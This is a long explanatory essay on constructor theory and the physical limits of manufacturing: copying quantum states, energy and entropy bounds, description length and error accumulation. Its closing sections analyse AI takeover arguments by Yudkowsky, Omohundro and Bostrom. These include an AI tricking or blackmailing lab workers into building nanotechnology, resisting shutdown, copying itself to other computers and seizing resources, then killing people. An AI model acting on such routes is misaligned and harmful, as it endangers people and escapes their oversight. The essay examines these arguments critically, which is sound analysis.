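In *Quantum mechanical Universal constructor*, Pati and Braunstein applied similar reasoning directly to von Neumann's machine. Their version has a quantum state $|\Psi\rangle$ to reproduce, a program $|P_U\rangle$ with full instructions for making it, a control unit, and a finite supply of blank states as raw material. One fixed operation must copy both the state and its program, leave the control unit ready, and then act again on the offspring until the blanks run out.

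Pati and Braunstein point out that the no-cloning theorem doesn't settle the matter by itself, because this machine has a complete description of what it copies. But the machine also has to copy the description. If it can do this for $|\Psi\rangle$ with program $|P_U\rangle$ and for $|\Phi\rangle$ with program $|P_V\rangle$, the overlaps before and after must again be equal. Let $s$ be the overlap of the two states, $p$ the overlap of their programs, and $c$ the overlap of the control unit's two final states. Then

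$$sp = (sp)^2\,c.$$

This is the equation from the no-cloning proof, applied to the state and its program together. Unless the two cases are identical, their states or their programs must be orthogonal.

Quantum states vary continuously, so a machine that could reproduce any state would need infinitely many orthogonal programs, an infinitely large register to hold them, and an infinite supply of blanks for copying that register. Pati and Braunstein conclude that no deterministic universal constructor with finite resources can reproduce arbitrary quantum states. Their result allows a machine that reproduces a set of orthogonal states, or any finite set of states if it has enough room for their programs. They also describe a machine that works only with some probability, and expect an approximate one to be possible.

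The approximate machine is the one that matters for Deutsch's definition. The possible states of a single qubit correspond to the points on a sphere. A grid of 1,000 latitudes and 1,000 longitudes gives a million states, which 20 bits are enough to label. The grid state nearest to any target would fail a test for that target at most about three times in a million. In Pati and Braunstein's model, each generation would use 21 blank qubits, one for the state and 20 for the program, so a supply of 1,000 blanks would last for 47 generations. A finer grid could make the error as small as desired.

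Another reply, from Marletto, is that the model requires too much. Its machine must reproduce an exact quantum state, whereas an organism only has to reproduce the property of being that kind of organism, which a great many states share. She adds that living things needn't be universal constructors. This is a good answer to Pati and Braunstein's claim that quantum theory fails to describe even a minimal living system, but it doesn't help to show that a universal constructor is possible. The finite grid does, because it removes the need for infinitely many programs.

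### States that take too long to reach

Time limits which quantum states can be produced, independently of any limits on copying or programs. In *Quantum simulation of time-dependent Hamiltonians and the convenient illusion of Hilbert space* (2011), Poulin, Qarry and colleagues considered many particles that start in a simple state. Each interaction has limited strength and involves at most a fixed number of particles, but it can act over any distance and change arbitrarily fast. Poulin and colleagues proved that if the time available grows only as a power of the number of particles, the reachable states make up an exponentially small fraction of all states.

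The proof works by counting. Poulin and colleagues first show that any such process can be closely imitated by a circuit that is not very long, where a circuit is a list of elementary steps on one or two qubits at a time. There are finitely many circuits of a given length, and the number of clearly different states grows far faster with the number of qubits than the number of these circuits does.

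Consider 100 qubits and a machine with ten kinds of elementary step. Each step can act on any of 10,000 ordered pairs of qubits, so there are 100,000 choices per step and $10^{5G}$ circuits with $G$ steps. A state of 100 qubits takes about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ real numbers to specify. To come within a distance of 0.1 of most states, which would pass for the right state 99% of the time, the number of circuits must satisfy

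$$10^{5G} \gtrsim 10^{2.5\times 10^{30}},$$

so $G$ must be at least about $5 \times 10^{29}$. At a billion steps per second this would take over a thousand times the age of the universe. By contrast, setting 100 ordinary bits to any chosen pattern takes at most 100 steps.

This does not rule out a universal constructor in Deutsch's sense, because his definition does not limit the resources that a task may take. If the laws of physics and the contents of the universe allow enough time and material to prepare one of these states, a universal constructor could do it by following a very long circuit. If they do not, the task is impossible, and no constructor could perform it.

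In practice, the result means that even a universal constructor would make only a tiny fraction of quantum states. Getting the instructions would also be hard, because the circuit for a typical 100-qubit state would take about $10^{31}$ bits to write down, far more than all the world's computers can store.

This may matter little for making useful things. Poulin and colleagues note that only a few parameters are needed to describe the states of many systems physicists care about, such as superconductors. A constructor limited to states it could reach quickly might still be able to make every kind of useful object, although their result does not show this.

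The counting also undermines Wigner's assumption about organisms. Poulin and colleagues say that the same conclusion holds for processes as for states, so a random matrix for a large system almost certainly describes a process that could not happen in a reasonable time. The interactions that do occur are all highly untypical, so it is no evidence against self-reproduction that it requires an untypical one.

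## Materials, energy, information and error

Deutsch's definition lets a universal constructor use as much time and material as a task needs, so large requirements don't rule out such a machine. In practice, the available time and material would limit what it or any less capable machine could make.

### Atoms and elements

Chemical reactions rearrange atoms without creating them, destroying them or changing their element, so a product can contain only elements that were in its raw materials. A tonne of pure sand (silicon dioxide) holds about 467 kilograms of silicon and 533 kilograms of oxygen but no carbon, so no chemical process can turn it into diamond, plastic or protein. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about which reactions an assembler could perform, but this limit applies whichever was right.

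A constructor has to remove any atoms in its raw materials that the product doesn't need. Making a gram of diamond from methane takes about 1.34 grams of methane and leaves 0.34 grams of hydrogen.

Turning one element into another means changing the number of protons in the nucleus, which takes a nuclear reaction. A nuclear reaction typically absorbs or releases about a million times as much energy per atom as a chemical one. In 2025, physicists at CERN reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei in the Large Hadron Collider had turned about 86 billion of them into gold between 2015 and 2018, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram.

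Deutsch considers the task of turning a mass $m$ of hydrogen into at least a mass $M$ of gold, using energy of at most $E$. Since mass and energy are equivalent, the task is impossible if

$$E < (M-m)c^2,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. To make 2 grams of gold from 1 gram of hydrogen, the machine needs at least

$$(0.002 - 0.001)\ \text{kg} \times (3\times10^8\ \text{m/s})^2 = 9\times10^{13}\ \text{joules}.$$

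This is 25 gigawatt-hours, or the output of a one-gigawatt power station for 25 hours.

Deutsch presumes that no constructor could get close to this limit, and his sketch of a near-optimal machine suggests one reason. Given plenty of energy, the machine would use a particle accelerator to turn the hydrogen into a slightly smaller mass of gold. It would then turn the remaining energy into pairs of particles and antiparticles, discard the antiparticles, and make more gold from the particles. The antiparticles weigh as much as the particles, so the machine has to create two grams of mass for each gram it keeps, which doubles the minimum energy to about $1.8\times10^{14}$ joules. A cleverer design probably couldn't avoid this, because in every experiment so far, new protons and neutrons have come with an equal number of antiparticles.

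If the machine has more than enough hydrogen, however, physics sets no minimum on the energy it must be given. Deutsch's machine would then run on a fusion reactor that burns some of the hydrogen, and make gold from the reactor's waste. Gold weighs about 0.8% less than hydrogen with the same total number of protons and neutrons, so a gram of hydrogen could become at most about 0.992 grams of gold, and would release about $7\times10^{11}$ joules. Supplying energy is unavoidable only when mass must be created. Changing elements is expensive today because accelerators waste nearly all their energy and produce very few of the desired nuclei.

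### Energy and free energy

Chemical construction takes much less energy than creating mass. Separating a gram of diamond into individual carbon atoms takes about 60 kilojoules, roughly a billionth of the energy needed to create a gram of mass.

A chemical reaction also has to satisfy a condition on free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. Chemists write it as $G = H - TS$, where $H$ is the heat content, $T$ the temperature and $S$ the entropy, a measure of disorder. The free energy of the products must not exceed that of the starting materials:

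$$G_{\text{products}} \leq G_{\text{starting materials}}.$$

Like the rule about atoms, this holds whatever the catalyst.

At room temperature, with the gases at atmospheric pressure, turning methane into diamond and hydrogen raises the free energy by about 54 kilojoules for every 12 grams of diamond. No catalyst or assembler can drive this reaction by itself. If the machine also takes in oxygen and burns the hydrogen to water, the total free energy falls by about 420 kilojoules, and the condition no longer rules out the task. Cells build proteins in the same way, by coupling the process to the splitting of ATP.

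The condition allows a construction to waste almost no free energy, and so to produce almost no entropy, but only if it runs very slowly and could almost as easily run backwards. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, worked out how much entropy a process must produce if it is hard to reverse. Let state I be a flask of broth with one bacterium, and state II the same flask with two. Then

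$$\frac{\langle Q\rangle}{k_BT} + \Delta S \;\geq\; \ln\frac{\pi(\text{I}\to\text{II})}{\pi(\text{II}\to\text{I})}.$$

Here $\langle Q\rangle$ is the average heat released, and $\Delta S$ is the change in entropy inside the flask, in units of Boltzmann's constant $k_B$. Together they make up the entropy that the process produces, so a process that leaves the flask's contents much more disordered may release little heat or none. On the right, $\pi(\text{I}\to\text{II})$ is the probability that one bacterium becomes two in a given time, and $\pi(\text{II}\to\text{I})$ is the probability that, in the same length of time, one of the two turns back into the food it was made from. The bound would be infinite if the process couldn't be reversed at all, but according to statistical mechanics even a bacterium has an extremely small chance of turning back into food.

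England estimated that chance for *E. coli*. A cell has about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links between amino acids in its proteins, and each would last about 600 years in water before breaking by itself. England argued that a bacterium is less likely to turn back into food than to have all these bonds break within the 20 minutes it takes to divide. This means the cell must release at least about $42\,k_BT$ of heat per bond, and changes in entropy add at most another $10\,k_BT$ to this minimum. The measured heat is about $220\,k_BT$ per bond, so England concluded that *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum. With his figure for the cell's dry mass, the measured heat is about 5 kilojoules per gram of new dry cell, about a third of the energy in a gram of sugar, and the minimum is about 1 kilojoule.

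### How far to trust the bacterial figure

The inequality is sound. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived it again from different assumptions. He also derived a similar relation that holds for quantum systems as well, and found that either could support England's discussion of biology.

The figure for *E. coli* is less secure. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) points out that England compared two extremely unlikely events. England estimated the chance of all the bonds breaking at about one in $e^{67{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. A bacterium might turn back into food by some easier route, for example if a neighbouring bacterium ran part of its metabolism backwards. Kolchinsky doesn't claim that this is more likely than all the bonds breaking, only that intuition is unreliable for such events. If such a route were more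 likely, England's minimum would be too high.

Kolchinsky mainly criticizes a simpler form of the bound, which many readers took as a general law of life. Under this form, a replicator that copies itself at a constant rate $g$ and decays at a constant rate $\delta$ must produce entropy of at least $\ln(g/\delta)$ per copy. This holds only if "decay" means turning back into the original ingredients, but real bacteria usually die and leave waste. *E. coli* dies at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. At that rate, the formula gives a minimum of $7.6\,k_BT$ for making a whole bacterium, less than the roughly $20\,k_BT$ a cell gets from splitting one ATP molecule. The actual figure is about $3.3\times10^{11}\,k_BT$, so the formula puts no useful limit on a bacterium.

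Kolchinsky also shows that no replicator can have both constant rates if decay means a return to the ingredients. When $n$ copies are present, the bound on entropy per copy becomes

$$\sigma \geq \ln\frac{g}{\delta} + \ln n.$$

The population can be arbitrarily large, so $\sigma$ would have to be infinite. In a simple replicating chemical, decay instead happens when two copies meet and one breaks down into its ingredients, so the decay rate rises with the square of the population.

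Every construction that is hard to undo must produce entropy, either by releasing heat or by leaving its materials and waste more disordered. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the minimum entropy a whole organism must produce. Jeremy England expected thermodynamics to limit growth less than other obstacles do, such as the speed of the slowest reactions, including the ribosome's.

### How long a description has to be

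A constructor also needs instructions, and for most possible objects these would be impractically long. Suppose a product has as many atoms as a gram of carbon, about $5\times10^{22}$, in fixed positions, and each atom can be any of four elements. Specifying each atom's element takes two bits, so specifying an arbitrary arrangement takes about $10^{23}$ bits.

No code can make the descriptions of most arrangements much shorter than the full list. If the list is $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ arrangements but fewer than $2^{L-99}$ descriptions at least 100 bits shorter, so fewer than two arrangements in $10^{30}$ can have one. A similar counting argument limits quantum programs.

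The main enzyme that copies DNA in bacteria copies about 1,000 letters, or 2,000 bits, a second. At that rate, it would take $5\times10^{19}$ seconds to read the description of one gram. That is 1.6 trillion years, more than 100 times the age of the universe. An electronic reader working at a trillion bits a second would take about 3,200 years. Many readers could share the work, and about $6\times10^{14}$ of the enzymes could finish in a day.

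Sharing does not reduce the size of the description. Storing $10^{23}$ bits would take about 50 grams of double-stranded DNA, 50 times the mass of the product. A tape that stored two bits in every atom would still need as many atoms as the product, and the constructor would first have to obtain this tape.

By comparison, the minimum energy cost of handling this information is trivial. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases heat of at least

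$$k_BT\ln 2,$$

or about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a memory into one. This lowers the memory's entropy by $k_B\ln 2$, and the second law requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. A constructor has to clear its working memory if it is to be ready for the next task. Erasing $10^{23}$ bits would cost at least 290 joules, enough to warm a gram of water by about 70 degrees. Real memories are far from this limit. At a picojoule per bit, the same job would take $10^{11}$ joules, or about 28 megawatt-hours.

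Reading a description doesn't require erasing it, so a constructor can produce a description once and reuse it for many copies. Deutsch notes that the known laws of motion never destroy information. A computer that seems to destroy information must be passing it to something else, which carries it away as waste. A machine that reversed its intermediate steps could therefore go below 290 joules, but it would need extra steps.

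The length of the description is thus a much greater obstacle than the energy needed to process it, so practical products must have short descriptions. Many useful things do, such as a perfect crystal, which can be described by its repeating unit and outer shape.

*E. coli* shows how short the description of a complicated object can be. Its dry matter contains about 26 billion atoms, nearly all of them hydrogen, carbon, oxygen or nitrogen, so listing the element of each would take about 50 billion bits. Its genome has about 4.6 million letters, or 9.2 million bits, which is more than 5,000 times shorter. The genome can be this short because the cell makes thousands of copies of a protein from one gene, and because most molecules can drift and don't need exact positions.

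Engineers would have to save space in the same way. Suppose a one-gram machine has parts of a million atoms each, in 1,000 different designs. The designs need only 2 billion bits, about 250 megabytes. But the machine has $5\times10^{16}$ parts, and choosing a design for each one separately would need another $5\times10^{17}$ bits. Reading these at a trillion bits a second would take about six days. So the arrangement of the parts must also follow a pattern if the machine is to be designed and built quickly.

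Even a universal constructor would only ever make a tiny fraction of possible objects, those with short descriptions.

### Errors add up

If each step of a construction fails with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ steps succeed is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

The approximation is good when $p$ is small. With an average of one error per 10,000 steps, a product made in 1,000 steps is flawless about 90% of the time, and one made in 10,000 steps is flawless 37% of the time. A product made in 100,000 steps is flawless about once in 22,000 attempts.

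The table compares processes by the number of steps at which half the products are still flawless. The figures for DNA are typical values for bacteria.

| Process | Chance of error per step | Steps for half to be flawless |
|---|---|---|
| Placing arsenic atoms in silicon (2024 experiment) | 3 in 100 | 23 |
| Making protein in a cell | 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 |
| Copying DNA, before any correction | About 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 |
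| Copying DNA, after correction | About 1 in a billion, or lower | 690 million or more |
| Placing every atom in a gram of carbon | About 1.4 in $10^{23}$ (required) | $5\times10^{22}$ |

The two rows for DNA show the effect of error correction. Without it, a bacterium would make about 46 mistakes each time it copied its genome. The copying enzyme checks each new letter and removes most of the wrong ones, and other enzymes later repair most of the rest, so fewer than one copy in 200 contains any mistake.

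Cells check proteins much less than DNA. Most proteins don't need more checking, because they are short and usually work even with a wrong amino acid somewhere. The giant muscle protein titin has about 34,000 amino acids, and at the usual error rate only about 3% of titin molecules would be perfect, yet muscles work. If cells can also discard the worst failures, they don't need every protein molecule to be accurate. DNA needs greater accuracy because a mistake there passes to every later generation.

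Building a gram of material with every atom in the right place would require an error rate far below anything in nature. Even at the accuracy of corrected DNA copying, a machine that placed $5\times10^{22}$ atoms would put about 50 trillion in the wrong place. Large products must therefore tolerate errors, or their builders must find and fix them during construction.

Testing parts before joining them greatly reduces the number of steps needed to make a flawless product. If a product takes a million steps, with an average of one error per 10,000 steps, the chance of building it without error in one run is $e^{-100}$, or about 4 in $10^{44}$. The builder can instead divide the work into 1,000 modules of 1,000 steps each and discard modules that fail a test. About 90% pass, so it makes about 1,105 modules to get 1,000 good ones. Joining them takes another 1,000 steps, which succeed about 90%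 of the time. Including failures, a flawless product takes about 1.2 million steps on average.

The share of finished products that contain faulty modules depends on the test. If the test passes one faulty module in every 1,000, about 10% of finished products will contain at least one. The description must also include the test's standard. Some faults cannot be detected without taking the module apart.

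Accuracy also requires free energy. England's inequality applies to a single placement as well as to a whole bacterium. A placement that is a million times less likely to undo itself than it was to happen, over equal times, must produce entropy of at least $\ln 10^6 \approx 14$ in units of $k_B$. At room temperature, placing a gram of carbon atom by atom with this reliability takes at least about 3 kilojoules of free energy. Making each placement $10^{23}$ times less likely to undo itself raises the minimum only to about 11 kilojoules. These minimums cover only keeping placements from reversing, and preventing the machine from picking up the wrong building block takes additional free energy.

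### Possible but unaffordable

A task is possible in Deutsch's sense if it can be performed at any accuracy short of perfection, however fast the required resources grow as errors get rarer. Suppose that the resources one machine needs rise with the logarithm of its accuracy (the inverse of its error rate), as the energy for preventing reversals does, and that those another needs rise in proportion to its accuracy. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a billion would triple the resources the first machine needs and multiply those the second needs by a million. Both tasks are possible, but the second might take more resources than anyone will ever have.

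A task can also specify the resources available. Making 2 grams of gold from 1 gram of hydrogen with at most $10^{12}$ joules is impossible, because it would violate conservation of energy. With $10^{15}$ joules, no known law forbids it. Deutsch imagines a graph of available hydrogen against available energy, on which a line separates the possible tasks from the impossible ones and gives the least energy that each amount of hydrogen requires. In principle, then, constructor theory could state exact resource requirements, although working them out for any real product would be very difficult.

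Deutsch defines the wealth of an entity as the set of transformations it could perform without creating new knowledge. He expects that once universal constructors exist, wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge. This seems right for factories and tools, which a universal constructor could build, but less convincing for copper or energy. A universal constructor could mine copper faster, but each gram of copper wire would still need a gram of copper, unless the machine made the metal by nuclear reactions.

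## What AI-risk arguments say about using people's atoms

Deutsch imagines universal constructors working for people who have the knowledge to program them. Some writers on the dangers of AI imagine machines of similar power working for an AI that has no interest in people, and argue that it would use the matter in people's bodies for something else. Other writers, and sometimes the same ones, expect people to die without supposing that the AI would use anyone's body. Between them they make three different claims about matter:

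- The strong claim is that an AI could turn any matter into nearly anything it wants.
- The limited claim is that an AI could put some of the matter or energy people depend on, such as farmland or electricity, to uses of its own.
- The side-effect claim is that people would die from an AI's industry even if it never used their own matter, for instance because it overheated the planet.

### The original passage

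The best-known sentence on using people's atoms comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the printed version, the AI has no feelings about you either way, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". People more often quote the draft Yudkowsky posted online, dated 31 August 2006, in which the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you".

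The sentence comes at the end of an argument about speed. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals two million times slower than light. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind that thinks like a human but a million times faster is physically possible. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

One might reply that such a mind could still act only as fast as human hands could move for it. Yudkowsky answers that it would look for faster hands. He compares it to a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few microns per second. People in that position would put all their creativity into building something faster. The first thing that occurs to him is molecular nanotechnology, because Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations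 a second. He imagines one way to get there:

1. The AI learns to design DNA sequences whose proteins fold into shapes that do particular jobs.
2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a primitive molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
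5. This machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

He guesses that this might take a week, which would give the fast mind about 19,000 years to think. He compares the machine in the fourth step to a ribosome. In Deutsch's terms, it would be a programmable constructor with a narrow repertoire, and the AI would use it to build constructors with wider repertoires.

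Yudkowsky says he made the scenario up, and he warns that extra detail makes a story less probable even when it makes it more convincing. He expects that if one route failed, the AI would try another. In his view, the AI needs "rapid infrastructure", meaning any way to change the outside world quickly and on a large scale. Nanotechnology would qualify because it operates fast and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which the machines could copy themselves. Von Neumann also gave his constructor a ready supply of parts, though his were switches and girders.

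Just before the sentence about atoms, Yudkowsky writes that an AI with such infrastructure could "repattern all matter in the solar system" to suit its goals, which would kill us unless the AI took account of the effect on people. He gives no reason why an AI would want human bodies specifically; people lose their atoms because they are a small part of the solar system that the AI rebuilds. He also doesn't say what the atoms would become, since that depends on the AI's goals.

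Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that cared about people and had molecular nanotechnology could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or thinking creatively. He suggests thinking of disease as a result of living cells not being programmable. An AI that made them programmable would cure cancer as a special case, along with diabetes.

Yudkowsky has a further reason for assuming so much power. He calls absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", because a design that would hurt people if the AI had magical abilities is a bad design anyway. An engineer testing a bridge likewise assumes heavier lorries than anyone expects to cross it. Assuming absolute power can be useful for testing designs even if no AI would have it, but the argument that an AI would actually take people's atoms works only if the assumption is true or nearly true.

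### Resources without a machine

At about the same time, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs would take resources, but his argument didn't rely on any particular machine. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes several tendencies that he expects in advanced AIs of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argues, it would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

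Omohundro summarised the argument in a talk at a Memphis conference in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy, and others can exploit it. A self-improving AI would have reason to remove such flaws from itself. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without them acts as if it were maximising a single score, called a utility function. If the score counts only chess games, harm to people doesn't lower it.

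Omohundro then lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and says that more of them would help with almost any goal. He doesn't mention people's bodies or say what the AI would make out of the matter, or how. An AI could take these resources by occupying land or diverting electricity, so his argument needs only the limited claim.

His later versions involve even less construction. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro (2013) has the chess robot seek more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to keep at least the tutors alive. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) says only that if more resources would help you play better chess, you should try to get them.

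### Matter that could serve almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI without competitors could still want more than a modest amount of matter, because the value of a resource depends on the available technology. With mature technology, he wrote, matter and energy "could be processed to serve almost any goal". They could become backup systems, defences, living things, or computers that make the AI think faster. Even an AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might use more and more resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

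The matter wouldn't have to come from Earth. Bostrom expects such an AI to build von Neumann probes, which are spaceships that repair and copy themselves. A single successful probe could start a process that eventually colonised much of the observable universe, so the AI wouldn't have to keep launching them. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that humans might be threats to the AI and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

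Bostrom's claim about matter is a little weaker than Yudkowsky's. He says that matter can serve almost any goal, which doesn't require that it can be made into almost anything, because one product, such as computers, might serve nearly every goal. He gives molecular nanotechnology "or some alternative still more capable physical manufacturing technology" as examples of the technology an AI would want. He also limits the argument to agents that have such technology. An agent without an efficient way to turn ordinary matter into something useful might find that acquiring more of it isn't worth the effort.

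In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that human beings consist of useful resources, such as "conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more local resources to survive. Elsewhere in the book, he suggested that people might die because an AI had destroyed their habitat by covering the Earth with solar panels, nuclear reactors and computing facilities. In that scenario, people die because the AI has taken the land and sunlight they need for food, not because it uses their atoms.

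In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned the resource argument into a mathematical model. Their agent lives in a universe divided into regions, and it can spend resources to change regions and gain resources from them. Broadly, they showed that an agent will strip a region it doesn't care about if this leaves it with more to spend on the regions it does care about. If stripping a region costs $c$ and yields $r$, then in the simplest case the agent does it whenever

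$$r > c.$$

The model represents resources as abstract quantities. It doesn't specify what kind of matter a region contains or what the agent can make from it, so it supports the resource argument but not any view about how much an AI could build.

### Constructor theory at the same institute

Constructor theory and these arguments about AI have a historical connection through the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Deutsch's founding paper, dated September 2012, lists the institute as one of his two affiliations, along with Oxford's Centre for Quantum Computation. In his paper on resources, published the same year, Bostrom thanks Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, for comments.

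In February 2014, Ord presented Deutsch's theory to a wider audience in *New theory probes the fundamental limits of technology*. He describes it as an extension of von Neumann's work on universal constructors that bears directly on which systems anyone could ever build. He thought it was too early to tell how important the theory would become.

Ord's article doesn't mention AI, and Bostrom's paper appeared a few months before Deutsch's, so neither is evidence that anyone at the institute used constructor theory to support a claim about people's atoms. The theory would have helped to state the claim precisely. In Deutsch's terms, Yudkowsky's 2008 version is that an AI could obtain a programmable constructor whose repertoire includes turning any matter in the solar system into nearly anything.

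### Paperclips, artificial bacteria and oceans

Yudkowsky restated his sentence in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, writing that an AI built to make paperclips doesn't hate you, but that you are "made out of atoms that it can use to make paperclips" (quoted in Caplan 2016). Leaving you alive would therefore have an opportunity cost, meaning that the AI would give up the paperclips it could have made from you. Taken literally, this version requires a machine that can turn a body, which is mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, into paperclips. Paperclips are usually steel, but the AI's might not have to be.

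*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky makes the strong claim more directly. The passage follows the same path as the 2008 chapter, from emailed DNA sequences to an artificial ribosome controlled by sound and then to molecular nanotechnology. After that, a superintelligence "just moves atoms around" into whatever structures it wants. He says any technology beyond molecular nanotechnology would be overkill from a human point of view.

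His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* begins the same way, but the AI's first molecular machines then build bacteria-sized machines out of diamond-like material. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same time. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* notes that Yudkowsky calls this a "lower bound" scenario, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much, and perhaps something worse that nobody has thought of.

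In this scenario, the AI takes its raw material from the air rather than from people's atoms, and people die because it attacks them. The machines could have a very narrow repertoire, because they need only make copies of themselves and a weapon.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story about how an AI might destroy humanity. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, lists the technologies in the final part of the story and describes all of them as speculative. The list includes artificial ribosomes, tiny molecular machines, and botulinum toxin, a natural poison that drones no larger than small insects might deliver. Later in the story, the AI boils the oceans to cool its machinery and repurposes stars for the energy in their hydrogen.

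Boiling the oceans would kill people as a side effect of the AI's industry, and it would require almost no ability to construct things out of seawater. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.3 million joules of heat and leaves the water molecules intact. The AI would need an enormous amount of machinery to produce enough heat to boil the oceans, but it could build that machinery from other materials.

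On the same page, If Anyone Builds It cites a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas, who later worked on the list of nine diamond-building tools. Freitas invented the word "ecophagy" for self-replicating machines consuming a planet's ecosystems. Such machines would use living things as raw material, which is closer to Yudkowsky's original sentence than boiling the oceans is.

### Whether nanotechnology is a premise

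Readers of these arguments have disagreed about whether they depend on molecular nanotechnology. *For FAI*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with a post by a professional designer of new materials who doubted that nanotechnology of the kind Yudkowsky described was physically practical. The poster also thought the argument didn't need it, because an AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and killing its enemies. In the poster's view, mentioning nanotechnology only added a detail that might be false, a mistake Yudkowsky himself had warned about in 2008.

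A commenter answered that nanotechnology was "just one example". An AI would have many ways to gain power, with new inventions or with existing technology, and at least one of them would probably work. If there were five independent ways and each had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

This is a good defence of the claim that an AI could gain power over people, provided that the ways really are independent, but a much weaker defence of the claim about atoms. An AI that rigged elections might rule the world without being able to make anything from a human body. Nanotechnology is only an example in the argument that an AI could defeat us, but the claim about atoms requires some manufacturing technology with a similarly wide range. Yudkowsky's phrase "or other rapid infrastructure" allows for a different technology, but that technology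 would still have to be able to rebuild any matter.

Another commenter in *For FAI* argued that machines that copied themselves no faster than bacteria could take a planet apart within a few decades, working like a large mine. They would need electricity and purified elements. If the commenter is right, an AI could use matter on an enormous scale with many machines that could do only a limited range of things, though it would need versatile machines to turn that matter into nearly anything.

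### How the authors move between claims

The table sorts the main versions by the matter or energy the AI would use, what it would become, and how.

| Version | What the AI uses | What it becomes | How | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | All matter in the solar system | Whatever suits its goals | Nanotechnology or other rapid infrastructure | Strong |
| Omohundro, 2008 talk | Space, time, free energy and matter | Not stated | Not stated | Limited |
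| Bostrom, 2012 | Matter and energy on Earth and beyond | Computers, defences, probes, living things | Mature technology, such as nanotechnology | Close to strong |
| Bostrom, 2014 | People's atoms, land and other local resources | Solar panels, reactors, computers | Nanotechnology | All three to some extent |
| Yudkowsky in Caplan, 2016 | People's atoms | Paperclips | Not stated | Strong |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Air and sunlight | Artificial bacteria that kill people | Molecular machines | Limited, and used as a weapon |
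| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Oceans and stars | Coolant and fuel | Several speculative technologies | Limited and side-effect |

The 2022 scenario fits these categories least well. The AI uses matter and energy that people share, but that isn't what kills them.

Yudkowsky's later scenarios require less construction ability than his 2008 chapter, but that doesn't mean he has given up the strong claim. He presents the artificial bacteria as a minimum, and he and Soares still expect a superintelligence to push its technology close to the limits of physics, though they add on their website that exactly how close doesn't matter. Their conclusion that everyone would die doesn't need the strong claim if the toxin or the boiling oceans would be enough. The sentence about people's atoms depends more on manufacturing, because an AI has no reason to collect atoms it can't use.

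## How much construction ability those arguments need

The strong, limited and side-effect claims all assume an AI whose goals give little weight to people's survival and which people cannot stop. Both assumptions are open to dispute. The claims differ in how much the AI would have to be able to build. For each claim, the table covers the same three questions that apply to any claim of universality.

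| Claim | Which products | From which inputs | With what outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Nearly anything | Any matter | None, once people and their factories are gone |
| Limited | A few useful kinds of machine | Ores, land and energy that people also use | Existing factories and workers, until the AI can replace them |
| Side-effect | More of the AI's own industry, and its power supply | Whatever is easiest to get | None, by the time people are dying |

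The strong claim is close to saying that an AI could get a universal constructor, but they aren't the same. An AI might want far fewer things than a universal constructor could make. On the other hand, Deutsch's definition sets no limit on time, and an AI that wanted to rebuild the solar system would need its machines to be fast as well as versatile.

Yudkowsky points out that until an AI had its own manufacturing, it would have no reason to kill the people who keep its computers running. Any version of the three claims in which everyone dies and the AI carries on therefore needs an industry that can run without people. Such an industry has to be closed, meaning that its machines can together make and repair all of their own parts. Freitas and Merkle calculated that their nine diamond-building tools could do this for each other.

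A closed industry needn't be universal, just as Langton's loop can make another loop and nothing else. But an industry that includes computers would have to make chips, along with the chemicals, lenses and machine tools that chip factories use, so in practice it could make a wide range of things. The world's industry is already closed if one counts people as part of it, so an AI lacks only a replacement for the people.

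### What a human body could become

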